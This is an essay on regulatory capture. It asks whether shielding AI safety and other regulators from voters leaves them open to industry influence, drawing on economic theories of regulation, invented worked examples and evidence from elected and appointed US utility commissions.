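# Whether Insulating AI Regulators from Voters Exposes Them to Industry Capture

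## What insulation and capture mean, and the claim that links them

Many governments keep some of their regulators at a distance from elections, a protection that lawyers and political scientists call insulation. Central banks are the best-known case, but supervisors of markets, utilities and workplaces often have similar protection, such as heads who serve fixed terms, limits on dismissing them, and funding from outside the yearly budget vote. The usual justification is that the harms a regulator guards against may take decades to appear, while a politician facing an election has an incentive to ask for a lower price or a faster approval now. Critics have long argued that without pressure from voters, the regulated companies become the strongest remaining influence and regulation shifts in their favour, an outcome called regulatory capture.

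The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Suppose a national AI safety body tests new models before release. Its director serves a seven-year term, no minister can dismiss her over an unpopular decision, and a standing levy funds her staff. Her office's usual callers are engineers and lawyers from the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know more than her staff about how the models work, they hold the test records she needs, and some are former colleagues of her deputies. Few voters could name the body. The question is whether the rules that protect her from the minister leave her exposed to the companies' influence.

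### The parts of insulation

Insulation means the rules that keep elected politicians and voters from directing a regulator. It has at least five parts:

- appointment: who chooses the heads, and from what pool
- term: how long they serve, and whether terms overlap elections
- dismissal: whether a president or minister can remove them at will or only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty
- budget: who sets it and where the money comes from
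- reporting line: whether the regulator must clear its rules, testimony or budget requests with a ministry

A legislature can grant some of these and withhold others. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, searched the founding statutes of 81 American federal agencies for seven marks of independence that overlap with this list. They found no mark that every supposedly independent agency shared. Only 23 of the 81 had statutory protection from dismissal, which most lawyers treat as the decisive mark. The Postal Service was among them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which would come near the top of most people's list of independent agencies, was not. In 2026 the Supreme Court struck down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (The Regulatory Review, *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, 2026). Datla and Revesz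 conclude that agencies lie along a spectrum, and that sorting them into "independent" and "executive" is more misleading than helpful.

An agency may also have more or less independence in practice than its statute grants. *The independence of regulatory authorities* separates formal independence, which is written in law, from *de facto* independence, which the law influences but does not fully determine. Datla and Revesz point out that firing an agency head hurts a president politically even where the law allows it, which gives some unprotected heads room to act. They also cite research showing that protected commissioners have generally resigned without protest when a president asked them to. A study that scores insulation from statutes alone may therefore be measuring something that matters little in practice.

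Budget independence is the part of insulation that most easily turns into dependence on industry, because fees that free a regulator from the legislature also tie it to the companies that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former American regulator of savings banks, collected fees from the institutions it supervised. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls it perhaps the worst offender among the bank regulators of its time, because it appeared to be courting fee-paying institutions by promising lax supervision. The danger was greatest because banks could choose their supervisor by changing their legal form. A levy that no AI developer could avoid would carry less of this risk.

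The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, gives the example of an electricity regulator under pressure from two sides. Politicians may oppose a price rise that the operator's costs justify, and the operator may lobby for a rise that its costs don't justify. Shielding the regulator from politicians does not by itself shield it from the operator, so independence from politicians and independence from industry need separate names.

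Many of the people who designed insulated agencies thought insulation would protect against capture. In a 2011 Jotwell review, Gillian Metzger reports the legal scholar Rachel Barkow's argument that independent agencies were often created more out of fear of capture than fear of presidents. Barkow concludes that the classic insulating devices of limits on dismissal, multi-member boards and party balance help, but often do not hold off a well-financed industry.

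### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* as a repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Because the industry must intend the shift and act to bring it about, this definition excludes much of what people casually call capture.

Capture does not include honest persuasion. Suppose a developer shows the AI safety body that one of its tests raises false alarms on harmless models, and the body drops the test. The company got its way because it was right. Bagley (2010) observes in *Agency Hygiene* that contacts between firms and regulators are mostly innocuous meetings, calls and emails, and a log of them proves little. To show capture, one would need to know whether the agency would have done its job more zealously without the undue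 pressure.

They also exclude policy that happens to suit the firms. Bagley's example is the federal agency for pipeline safety, which drew renewed criticism after a gas pipeline exploded in California in September 2010 and killed seven people. Capture might explain the agency's record, but so might a lack of legal powers, too few inspectors, incompetence, or a tacit decision to accept occasional accidents because preventing every one would cost too much. The agency also relies on state regulators to police pipelines that stay within one state, so the industry might have captured those regulators instead. Even the innocent explanations can be hard to separate from industry influence, since an agency may have too few inspectors because firms lobbied the legislature to keep the number low.

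A harder case is the regulator who has come to see the world as the industry does. Kwak calls this cultural capture, meaning influence that works through shared, unspoken assumptions rather than bribes, job offers or arguments on the merits. He describes three routes. Regulators trust people they regard as members of their own group (identity), defer to people they regard as richer, cleverer or more successful (status), and listen to people they meet socially (relationships). In a 2010 example of the first, an employee of a large bank's regulator told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you." The executive had introduced himself, taking the employee for one of the visiting staff who were setting up the new consumer finance bureau.

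Kwak's support for these mechanisms comes largely from experiments on people who were not regulators. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though platoons were assigned at random. In another experiment, players offered more money to people labeled "stars", supposedly for their results on a trivia quiz, although the labels were close to random. Officials are probably not immune to such effects. But nobody has measured how much they affect a regulator's decisions, and Kwak concedes that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture determined an outcome.

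Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for that difficulty. On their account, a shared outlook counts as capture only if it harms the public and the firms deliberately set out to create it. Two regulators could favor light rules for different reasons, one because the industry cultivated her and the other because such views were fashionable among intellectuals, and only the first would be a case of capture. This matters for the AI body in the example because its staff would share training, vocabulary and friends with the people they test, whether or not any company planned it.

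### The standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss derive from their definition three things that anyone alleging capture ought to supply. The first is a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong. The second is evidence that policy moved away from that benchmark and towards the industry. The third is evidence that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

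Much of what is cited as proof of capture falls short, including a famous letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney predicted that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars and senators have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it records the forecast of one man with a stake in the matter and contains no direct evidence of what the commission later did.

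Almost no case meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business until its abolition, the closest American case, but even there they find proof of effective industry action elusive. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases because they think false diagnosis is the more common error. The definition's three parts can still serve as a checklist, and a study that provides evidence for only one or two of them can be informative, as long as its result isn't reported as capture.

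Carpenter and Moss mention two possible benchmarks for the public interest, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics, but do not choose between them. If the benchmark is what majorities choose, an insulated regulator that departs from voters' wishes has departed from the public interest by definition, which assumes half of what critics of insulation conclude. A fair test needs a measure of good regulation that does not simply restate voters' wishes, such as deaths, prices, bank failures, or drugs withdrawn after approval.

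Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would gain from scrapping the rules or replacing the agency. Even if insulated regulators are weakly captured, whether to insulate them still depends on how they would act under a minister.

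### Rules too lax and rules that shut out rivals

Capture can push regulation in two opposite directions. In the older theory, which economists associate with George Stigler's 1971 work, firms acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture. They use "corrosive capture" for capture that makes rules or their enforcement weaker than the law intended or the public interest requires, and they think most recent alarm about capture concerns this kind. They also suspect that cultural capture works better for corrosive capture than for entry-barrier capture, because firms can more easily agree to argue for fewer rules than for barriers that would help some of them and hurt others.

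Carpenter and Moss come nearest to the claim about insulation when they discuss corrosive capture. Voters have at least had the chance to approve when elected legislators weaken a rule, but Carpenter and Moss write that when an agency does so, it is often because the regulator has become more independent of the legislature. They offer this as a plausible pattern and do not test it.

AI companies face both charges. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy, who worried mainly about absent regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others. The channels of influence they named most often were agenda-setting (in 15 of the 17 interviews) and advocacy (13); seven raised cultural capture through status. These are a small group's opinions about what capture would look like, and they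 do not establish that it has occurred. The opposite accusation is that large developers welcome licences and compulsory tests because smaller rivals and open-model projects could not afford them. Both charges can be true of the same rule, since an expensive licence with an easy test would keep out newcomers without restraining the companies that obtained it.

### The claim in four premises

The argument that insulation exposes a regulator to capture rests on four premises:

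1. Voters push for stricter rules.
2. Insulation weakens that push.
3. It leaves industry's push intact.
4. Nothing else fills the gap.

The conclusion depends on all four. It also applies mainly to corrosive capture, because if the danger is instead that rules keep new firms out, voters who demand stricter rules may be helping the incumbents.

Opinion polls seem to favour the first premise. In a Harris poll that Carpenter and Moss cite, 73% of Americans supported stricter regulation of food safety, 70% of the safety of medicines and 69% of banks and financial services. But an issue disciplines politicians only if it is salient, meaning that it carries weight when people vote, and a technical regulator may carry almost none. Bagley suggests that hardly anyone has heard of the pipeline agency, and he expects legislators to win no votes by reforming a captured agency. The premise would gain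 support if politicians lost votes over lax regulation and tightened it in response, and lose support if voters did not notice or pushed the wrong way, as when they resist an electricity price that ought to rise.

One could test the second premise by comparing regulators that do the same job with different degrees of insulation, to see whether the more insulated ones respond less to the public. The premise is weaker if presidents can get regulators to resign by asking, or can steer an agency through appointments. The case for insulation would then be weaker too, because it also assumes that the rules insulating regulators work.

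The third premise looks the most doubtful, because industry exerts much of its influence through politicians. Firms lobby legislators to cut an agency's funds, and an agency may leave a subject alone to avoid angering a powerful senator; Bagley lists both among the forms that capture takes. Insulation would block some of this influence, but it would leave the direct kinds, such as the regulator's need for the firms' information, the hope of a job with them, and the shared outlook that Kwak describes. Formal models of capture give conflicting answers about whether the political or the direct influence is greater. History does not settle the question either. According to Datla and Revesz, it was clear by the 1960s that America's independent agencies suffered from capture and poor decisions just as executive agencies did, and reformers proposed more presidential control as the remedy. That record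 counts against the view that insulation prevents capture, but it does not show that insulation caused it.

The fourth premise might be wrong because other forces could counter industry influence, including courts, the press, outside scientists, an agency's concern for its reputation, and the commitments of its own staff. Kwak contrasts the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who want to protect the environment, with the bank regulators before 2010, none of which had consumer protection as its main task. One test would be to compare equally insulated regulators with strong and weak counterweights. The premise would gain support if both groups gave way to industry as readily, and fail if the counterweights made a clear difference. Many regulators lack even obvious safeguards. An OECD survey found that over half placed no restriction on the jobs their professional staff held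 before or after working there. A legislature could write such a restriction into the founding law of an AI body, along with guaranteed funds and the power to gather its own information, without giving any minister a say in its decisions.

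## Why theory predicts both more capture and less

Theories of capture disagree about insulation because they differ on how industry gains influence. If firms do it by winning over politicians, a regulator that politicians cannot direct should be harder to capture. Other theories hold that firms influence the agency from within, by knowing more than its staff or by being the only ones who participate in its proceedings. In that case, insulation could make capture easier, because it excludes politicians who might have objected.

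### Buying policy from politicians

The economist George Stigler put the first view most bluntly in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. His article became the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase.

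Stigler treats regulation as something firms buy. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has, to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products, or fix prices. Firms often prefer entry barriers over cash subsidies because they would have to share the cash with newcomers. Stigler's example is the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

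The seller is a political party, which needs votes and resources. An industry can supply both, through campaign contributions, fund-raising, and efforts to mobilise supporters and disperse opponents. Voters rarely stop the deal, because each loses too little to make learning about it worthwhile. They also cast one vote on many issues at once, a feature that Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate later built into a model of utility regulation. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face all ten working for a rival. In Stigler's view, nobody can hold office on the combined support of everyone who opposes oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary navy yards.

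Stigler's most vivid evidence comes from the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, and where the roads were better. Those three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. A second test, on when states began to license occupations, gave weaker results, which Stigler conceded were not robust. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), a survey of the field, Richard Posner thought the economists' version of capture theory the most promising but found significant weaknesses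 in both the theory and its evidence.

If industry gains influence by offering votes and campaign money, insulation should reduce capture, because an official who never runs for office has little use for either. Stigler thought the Interstate Commerce Commission worked for the railroads, and his remedy was to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than service to the carriers. Fixed terms and a ban on later jobs in the industry would partly separate commissioners' rewards from that service.

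But the commission was already an independent federal agency, as was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which according to Stigler had not let in a new major airline since 1938. Either the agencies were too weakly insulated, since Congress still controlled their statutes and budgets, or the carriers influenced them by some other means. Stigler's statistics don't show which explanation is right, because they concern laws that elected state legislatures passed.

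### Peltzman's bargain

Sam Peltzman made the theory less one-sided in his 1976 article *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. His regulator wants political support and can get it from both firms and consumers. Write M for that support, p for the regulated price and π for the industry's profit:

M = M(p, π)

Support falls when the price rises, because consumers object, and grows when profit rises, because the industry rewards its friends. Profit itself depends on the price, climbing from zero at the competitive price to a peak at the monopoly price. The regulator therefore raises the price until the support gained through extra profit just equals the support lost among consumers:

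(support per unit of profit) × (extra profit per unit of price) = support lost per unit of price

At the monopoly price, profit is at its maximum, so a small price cut costs the firms almost nothing and still pleases consumers. A regulator who wants support will always make that cut. At the competitive price, firms earn no profit, so a small increase is worth a great deal to them. The regulator will grant some increase unless consumers react very strongly, so the price normally settles between the two.

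In an invented example, a product costs 2 to make and customers buy 10 − p units at price p, so the industry's profit is (p − 2)(10 − p). The competitive price is 2 and the monopoly price is 6. A politician who gains one unit of support for each unit of profit and loses four for each unit added to the price does best by setting a price of 4. The price would be 5 if consumers cared half as much, and 2 if they cared twice as much.

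Only the ratio between the two pressures matters here. If insulation halved the influence of both consumers and the industry, the price would stay at 4. It would rise only if consumers lost a larger share of their influence than the industry did. Peltzman's model therefore supports the claim that insulation leads to capture only if insulation weakens voters' influence proportionally more than the industry's.

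### Which tasks suit unelected officials

In *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini ask which policy tasks a society should give to politicians and which to unelected officials. In their model, a politician wants to be re-elected, while an official wants to look competent to professional peers and future employers. They find the official preferable for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort and it is very uncertain whether the person who gets the job will have that ability.

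The second part of Alesina and Tabellini's work, published in 2008, deals with tasks that create winners, losers and lobbies. In a 2005 draft, they prefer politicians if, among other conditions, vested interests do not have large stakes in the outcome. In the 2003 version, they add that the reverse conditions favour bureaucrats. On this account, a rich and powerful industry is a reason to insulate its regulator, which is the opposite of what critics of insulation conclude.

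The case for unelected officials is clearest when firms lobby with campaign money, which is useless to officials who don't run for election. But an official can spend a bribe as readily as a politician can. The case is therefore weaker wherever firms can offer private benefits, including legal ones such as a well-paid job after leaving office.

Alesina and Tabellini's criteria favour insulated officials for some parts of AI regulation and politicians for others. Testing a model for dangerous abilities suits insulated officials because it is technical work in which skill matters a great deal, and the frontier developers have large stakes in the result. Deciding how much risk to accept in exchange for the benefits of AI suits politicians because the public's preferences are uncertain and policy must stay flexible. The criteria could therefore support having an insulated body run the tests and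 an elected government decide what counts as passing. Politicians might not choose this division on their own, however. Alesina and Tabellini (2004) show that when politicians decide what to delegate, the outcome generally differs from the best one.

### Agencies that lose their audience

Marver Bernstein had taken a much gloomier view of insulated agencies in his 1955 book *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, which described a commission's life in four stages. In gestation, public anger over some abuse produces a law and an agency. In youth, the agency is zealous but inexperienced, and faces firms with better lawyers. In maturity, the public and the legislators who fought for the law move on to other causes, and the agency settles into routine and tries to stay on good terms with the firms. In old age, it mostly protects the existing order in the industry.

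Bernstein argues that independence makes the decline worse because a regulator fighting a powerful industry needs political allies, and insulation takes away the president or minister who might have defended a strict decision. This adds to the usual complaint that insulation frees a regulator from pressure to be strict. If ministers cannot dismiss an AI safety director, they may also be unwilling to defend her when a developer attacks her findings.

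Bagley makes a similar argument against making a new watchdog independent. He reasons that an agency without a natural constituency or the stature of the Securities and Exchange Commission or the central bank would probably sink into obscurity. Bernstein's cases cannot show that independence causes the decline, however, because they were all independent commissions, with no comparison group of regulators under direct political control. Datla and Revesz report that executive agencies had the same troubles by the 1960s, which suggests that agencies may lose public attention under either arrangement.

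*Regulatory Capture, Public Interest and the Public Agenda* (Levine and Forrence, 1990) offers a way to separate insulation from lack of scrutiny. Its central concept is slack, the room an official has to depart from what informed voters would want without being penalized. Slack exists because watching a regulator takes time and effort. It shrinks when a scandal or a political campaign puts an issue on the public agenda, because information about the issue becomes easier to get. A regulator can thus be well insulated and closely watched, as central banks are, or report directly to a minister and still have plenty of slack because nobody is watching.

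An official with room to manoeuvre might use it to please firms, or to pursue her own idea of the public good when the legislature would rather please the firms. Which she does depends on what she wants, and theory offers little guidance on that. Scholars have variously assumed that officials seek bigger budgets, more power, more autonomy or an easier life. In *Designing Agencies*, Gersen (2011) reports a consensus that nobody knows what the typical official is trying to maximise.

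### Paying an agency to keep quiet

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out in detail how a regulator's private knowledge becomes worth buying. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1991, describe a firm, an agency that inspects it, and a Congress that pays the firm's costs plus a fee. The problem develops as follows:

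1. The firm has either efficient or inefficient technology, and only the firm knows which. Its managers can also lower costs through effort, which they dislike.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of which technology the firm has, and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it.
3. Congress sees the firm's costs and output and reads the agency's report. It cannot check whether a report of "nothing found" is true.
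4. If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, Congress sets a fee that only just compensates the managers for their effort.
5. If the agency reports nothing, an efficient firm can pose as an inefficient one. It reaches the same cost target with less effort and keeps the difference, which economists call an informational rent.
6. The firm therefore gains from the agency's silence, and can offer the agency part of the gain.

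Let ψ(e) be what effort e costs the managers, and Δ the cost advantage of the efficient technology. The rent from silence is then

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δ)

Favours are an inefficient way to pay people, partly because they carry legal risk. A favour worth 1 to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ, where λ measures the waste. To keep the agency honest, Congress must pay it an extra reward s for proof that the firm is efficient, large enough that

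(1 + λ) × s ≥ Φ(e)

Suppose, for illustration, that effort costs e²/2, the technology gap is 2, and Congress expects effort of 6 from an inefficient firm, which costs that firm 18. An efficient firm posing as inefficient needs effort of only 4, which costs 8, so it gains 10 if the officials stay silent. If each favour costs the firm 1.25 times what it is worth to the officials, the firm can offer them favours worth up to 8 to them, and Congress has to match that.

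Congress can also make the agency's silence less valuable to the firm. If it expects effort of only 5 from an inefficient firm, the efficient firm's rent falls from 10 to 8 and the necessary reward from 8 to 6.4. Laffont and Tirole show that the best policy combines a reward for the agency with weaker incentives for the firm. No bribe then changes hands, so an investigator who looked only for favours would find none. But the threat of bribery still harms the public, because the weaker incentives mean less cost-cutting, lower output and a higher price in some cases.

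Congress keeps the agency honest by making its rewards depend on what it reports. In practice, it can cut the agency's budget, reorganise it, or hold embarrassing hearings. If the law fixes the agency's funds and protects its head whatever it reports, s is zero, and by their condition any favour that officials value is enough to keep them silent. This is probably the best formal argument that insulation exposes a regulator to capture, and it assumes a particular kind of information dependence, in which the legislature relies on the agency. If only the AI regulator sees a model's test results, it could call a worrying result inconclusive, and a legislature without its own testers could not tell.

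But the argument assumes that Congress wants what is best for society. Laffont and Tirole admit that this oversimplifies, since legislators are open to influence too. They suggest that the "agency" in the model could stand for a real agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it. If the committee shares in the favours, making the agency independent of the committee may reduce the firm's influence.

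They list five ways to influence an agency: bribes, the prospect of a job, personal relationships, holding back public criticism of the agency, and payments or votes for the elected officials who have power over it. Only the last involves politicians, so insulation would not affect the first four.

Other rules can affect those four. In the invented case, a ban on later employment that doubled the cost of a favour would halve the reward Congress must pay. Laffont and Tirole note that such bans have a drawback, because people who understand an industry well enough to regulate it are scarce.

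Adding a rival pressure group is a less reliable remedy for capture than it looks. Laffont and Tirole add residents who want the firm to produce less because its pollution harms them. When the agency can prove that the firm is inefficient, the residents want it to stay silent, because output is lower when Congress is uninformed. The more power the residents have, the higher the firm's rent. Consumers who want more output have no such reason to pay for the agency's silence, because they gain when the facts come out. The result about residents depends heavily on the assumption that Congress cannot shut the firm down, so it does not apply to environmental groups in general. Still, it suggests asking whether any group proposed as a counterweight wants the agency's information published. An association of outside scientists probably would, while a defence ministry with its own uses for a model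 might side with the developer in keeping results secret.

### Designing for one-sided pressure

Rachel Barkow's *Insulating Agencies* (2010) begins from the situation that worries critics most, in which a well-organised industry pushes one way and hardly anyone pushes back. Since limits on dismissal and the other classic devices often fail against such pressure, she adds five "equalizing factors". A review on Jotwell goes through her design features, which by subject are:

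- money: the agency sends its budget request straight to Congress instead of through the White House budget office
- people: the law requires its heads to have particular expertise, and restricts them from later taking jobs with the firms they regulated
- shared powers: other federal agencies or the states can also make rules or enforce them, so that firms have to win over more than one regulator
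- information: the agency can publish what it knows, which may prompt private lawsuits or win political allies
- allies: the agency builds ties with public advocacy groups or gives them a formal role inside it

Of these measures, only the budget rule does much to keep politicians out. The others limit the industry's direct influence or bring in someone to oppose it, so a legislature could also add most of them to an agency under a minister.

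For evidence, Barkow compares two consumer agencies. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had the traditional protections and, according to the Jotwell review, was notoriously ineffective. The consumer finance bureau had several of the newer features. The commission's weakness shows that protection from dismissal is not enough. But the comparison can't show that the other features work, because Congress had only just created the bureau when she wrote and it had almost no record. The commission's poor performance alone also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

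In a reply, Bagley accepts most of this and asks what to do about agencies that firms have already captured. Barkow's advice is useful when a legislature creates or rebuilds an agency, but this rarely happens because reform wins no votes and firms that like an agency as it is will resist. Bagley concludes that reformers lack both information about where capture exists and the political will to act on it.

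Two kinds of American watchdog might supply the information, but he finds both inadequate. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, usually acts at the request of a congressional committee, whose members may be part of the problem. Inspectors general work inside agencies and have nearly unlimited access to staff and documents. One reported improper contacts between the offshore-drilling regulator and the oil industry before the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. But their main job is to find fraud and waste after the fact, and each looks at a single agency, so they tend to miss pressure that reaches the agency through legislators.

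Bagley proposes a separate body to look for capture across the federal government. Its investigators would read emails, interview civil servants, follow political donations, and check whether officials had dropped cases or traded favours for jobs. It would borrow specialists from the agencies it examined. Bagley thinks there is only a modest risk that investigators would see capture everywhere and frighten regulators out of ordinary contact with firms. He also doubts that anyone could capture the new body, because it would deal with so many industries that no single one could dominate it. A similar body that covered only an AI regulator would lack that protection.

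Bagley would put this body in the White House, where a critical report would attract attention. The president also often has the power to reorganise an agency without a new law, as the Obama administration did when it split the offshore-drilling regulator into three after the spill. Bagley accepts that a president may also favour particular industries, but replies that no watchdog can help much under a government that doesn't want to listen. To prompt Congress to act, he suggests compulsory hearings on each report. He also considers letting reforms take effect automatically unless Congress objects, but thinks it is too early for that.

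Bagley thus asks elected politicians to help cure capture, although he counts them among its channels. That is reasonable only if their attention to regulators sometimes does more good than harm. Stigler would expect the regulated firms to have bought that attention, while Bernstein thought the lack of it ruined the commissions.

### An invented example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on these assumptions. Suppose an agency sets the strictness of its rules, on a scale from 0 to 10, as a weighted average of what three groups want. Voters, acting through politicians, want 10 and have a weight of 0.3. Industry wants 2 and has a weight of 0.4. The officials' professional peers want 7 and have a weight of 0.3.

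(0.3 × 10) + (0.4 × 2) + (0.3 × 7) = 5.9

If the agency is insulated, voters drop out and the remaining weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Strictness then falls to (0.8 + 2.1) ÷ 0.7, or about 4.1, as critics of insulation predict. This result depends on two of the assumptions, as the other cases show.

| Assumption | Before insulation | After insulation |
|---|---|---|
| Voters want 10; industry acts directly on the agency | 5.9 | 4.1 |
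| Voters want 3; industry acts directly on the agency | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Voters want 10; half of industry's weight runs through politicians | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Voters want 10; all of industry's weight runs through politicians | 5.9 | 7.0 |

Voters might want only 3 because they pay little attention to the risk and notice mainly the price or the delay. In that case, insulation makes the rules slightly stricter. When industry acts directly, removing voters loosens the rules if they want more than 4.1, the average of what the other two groups want, and tightens them if they want less. Industry may have helped shape what voters want. Bagg (2020) argues in *Fighting Power with Power* that those with concentrated private power use it to shape the political agenda and media stories.

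How industry exerts its influence matters as much. If it works entirely through campaign money and friendly legislators, as in Stigler's account, insulation removes industry's influence along with the politicians', leaving only the peers and a strictness of 7. But removing half of industry's weight would not make up for the loss of strict voters. On these numbers, insulation would have to remove nearly four-fifths of it to keep strictness at 5.9.

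The example treats the groups' pressures as separate and adds them up, which can be wrong, as it is in Laffont and Tirole's case of the polluted residents. It also doesn't show whether 7 is a better rule than 4. It does give a rough estimate of how strong a counterweight would have to be. Under the theory of agency reputation, officials resist firms to protect their standing with expert audiences, which would amount to a greater weight for the peers. Because the peers want only 7, their weight would have to grow almost fivefold to bring an insulated agency back from 4.1 to 5.9. A public advocate inside the agency who wanted 10 could do the same with a weight of 0.3, which is what the voters had before.

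## Elected and appointed utility regulators in the American states

Most American electricity companies are local monopolies, and each state has a public utility commission that decides what the privately owned ones may charge. In most states the governor or the legislature appoints the commissioners, but in ten states voters elect them, according to Canary Media's *Voters in 9 states will pick the people overseeing their power bills* (2026). Both kinds of commission do much the same job, so comparing them is the most direct test available of whether insulating regulators from voters helps the industry.

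A utility that wants to change its prices has to justify them at a hearing much like a trial. As Guerriero (2009) explains in *Accountability in Government and Regulatory Policies*, commissioners examine witnesses and experts, consumer groups and shareholders can take part, and the commission's own staff in practice proposes the decision. The losing side can appeal to a high court, whose judges are also either elected or appointed, depending on the state. Between 1974 and 1979, the losing side appealed about 37% of decisions on average, and the courts partly reversed about 44% of those cases.

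### One vote for many issues

In the simplest models of democracy, where politicians compete for the voter in the middle, elected regulators are no friendlier to consumers than appointed ones, and the two systems produce the same prices. This is because governors also face elections. If most voters want cheap electricity, a governor has as much reason to appoint a regulator who will provide it as voters have to elect one.

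Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain how they could differ. A governor's election bundles electricity with schools, taxes, crime and everything else a governor does, and each voter has only one vote to cast on the whole bundle. Take an invented state with 100 voters:

1. Ninety are ordinary consumers. They want low electricity prices but care ten times as much about schools, and they split evenly between party A's school policy and party B's.
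2. Ten own shares in the electricity company or work for it. They want high prices and care ten times as much about that as about schools, on which they also split evenly.
3. If both parties promise a regulator who will keep prices low, everyone votes on schools and the parties tie at 50 votes each.
4. If B instead promises a regulator who is friendly to the company, it keeps its 45 consumers, who don't like the promise but care more about schools. It also wins all ten of the company's supporters, and beats A by 55 to 45.
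5. A has to make the same promise to catch up. The parties tie again, and the company gets its regulator although 90 of the 100 voters wanted the opposite.

When voters elect the regulator separately, they no longer have to weigh schools in that choice, and the candidate who promises low prices wins by 90 to 10. Besley and Coate's argument also holds if the industry offers campaign contributions instead of votes.

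The result holds only if very few people choose a governor based on electricity policy. If 12 of the consumers, six from each side of the schools question, voted on their power bills instead, a party that promised low prices would beat a company-friendly one by 51 to 49. Electricity would then matter to enough voters that the governor would appoint a pro-consumer regulator, and electing the regulator separately would change little.

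This model supports only part of the case against insulation. It shows that voters can lose their influence over a regulator whom someone else chooses. But the company gets its way through the governor, as in Stigler's theory, rather than through the commissioners. The model doesn't cover a regulator who answers to neither voters nor politicians.

Guerriero also objects that the industry could still bribe a regulator after she wins her election. He offers a different reason why elections might lower prices. In his model, as in Laffont and Tirole's, only the company knows its true costs. Elected regulators and judges work harder than appointed ones to uncover those costs if voters reward the effort enough, while regulators who hope for a job in the industry work less hard. On this account, elections reduce information dependence, which they don't affect in most other theories.

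### What happened to prices

*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002) summarises evidence that Besley and Coate collected on electricity prices in 40 states that did not switch between electing and appointing their commissioners from 1960 to 1997. They compared household, commercial and industrial prices separately, adjusting for each state's production costs, population and economy, and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. Household prices were significantly lower in states with elected commissioners, saving each household around $60 a year in 1992 dollars.

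Besley and Coate also tested how far commissions let companies pass changes in their costs on to customers. Leaving out the other adjustments, the comparison takes this form:

price = state's usual level + effect of the year + a × cost + b × (cost, in electing states only)

Besley and Coate found that when costs changed, elected commissioners passed on less of the change to prices than appointed ones did. This is better evidence than the difference in price levels, which can also reflect permanent features of a state, such as a river that provides cheap power. It is less clearly good for consumers, though, because a commission that holds prices steady when fuel costs rise may also hold them steady when fuel costs fall.

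Earlier researchers had mostly found no clear effect from whether regulators were elected or appointed. Primeaux and Mann (1985), in *Voter power and electricity prices*, expected the price rises of the 1970s to make elected regulators much tougher than appointed ones. Relative prices moved in the expected direction, but the method of selection had no consistent, statistically significant effect. Boyes and McDowell (1989), in *The selection of public utility commissioners*, report that a great many studies had found the same.

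Primeaux and Mann suggest some reasons. Commissioners may have little room to choose, because fuel prices, procedural laws and the courts constrain them, and a commission with too few staff cannot monitor a company properly. Consumers may also stop taking part in hearings because they assume that an elected commissioner will look after them. Besley mentions William Gormley's finding that consumer movements were much more likely to be active in states that appointed their commissioners, which fits this last suggestion. If that suggestion is right, other groups partly replace the influence of voters where commissioners are appointed, contrary to the fourth premise, and a comparison of prices will understate the effect of elections alone.

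Besley thinks the newer evidence overturns the older. Most of the early studies compared states within a single year, when a drought or a new power station could distort the results, while he and Coate compared averages over nearly four decades. A later paper, *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?*, also found decisions that favoured consumers, this time in both electricity and natural gas. But those decisions favoured industrial customers as well as households, which is hard to explain as an effort to win votes, since companies can't vote. Besley and Coate's result for households fits that explanation better.

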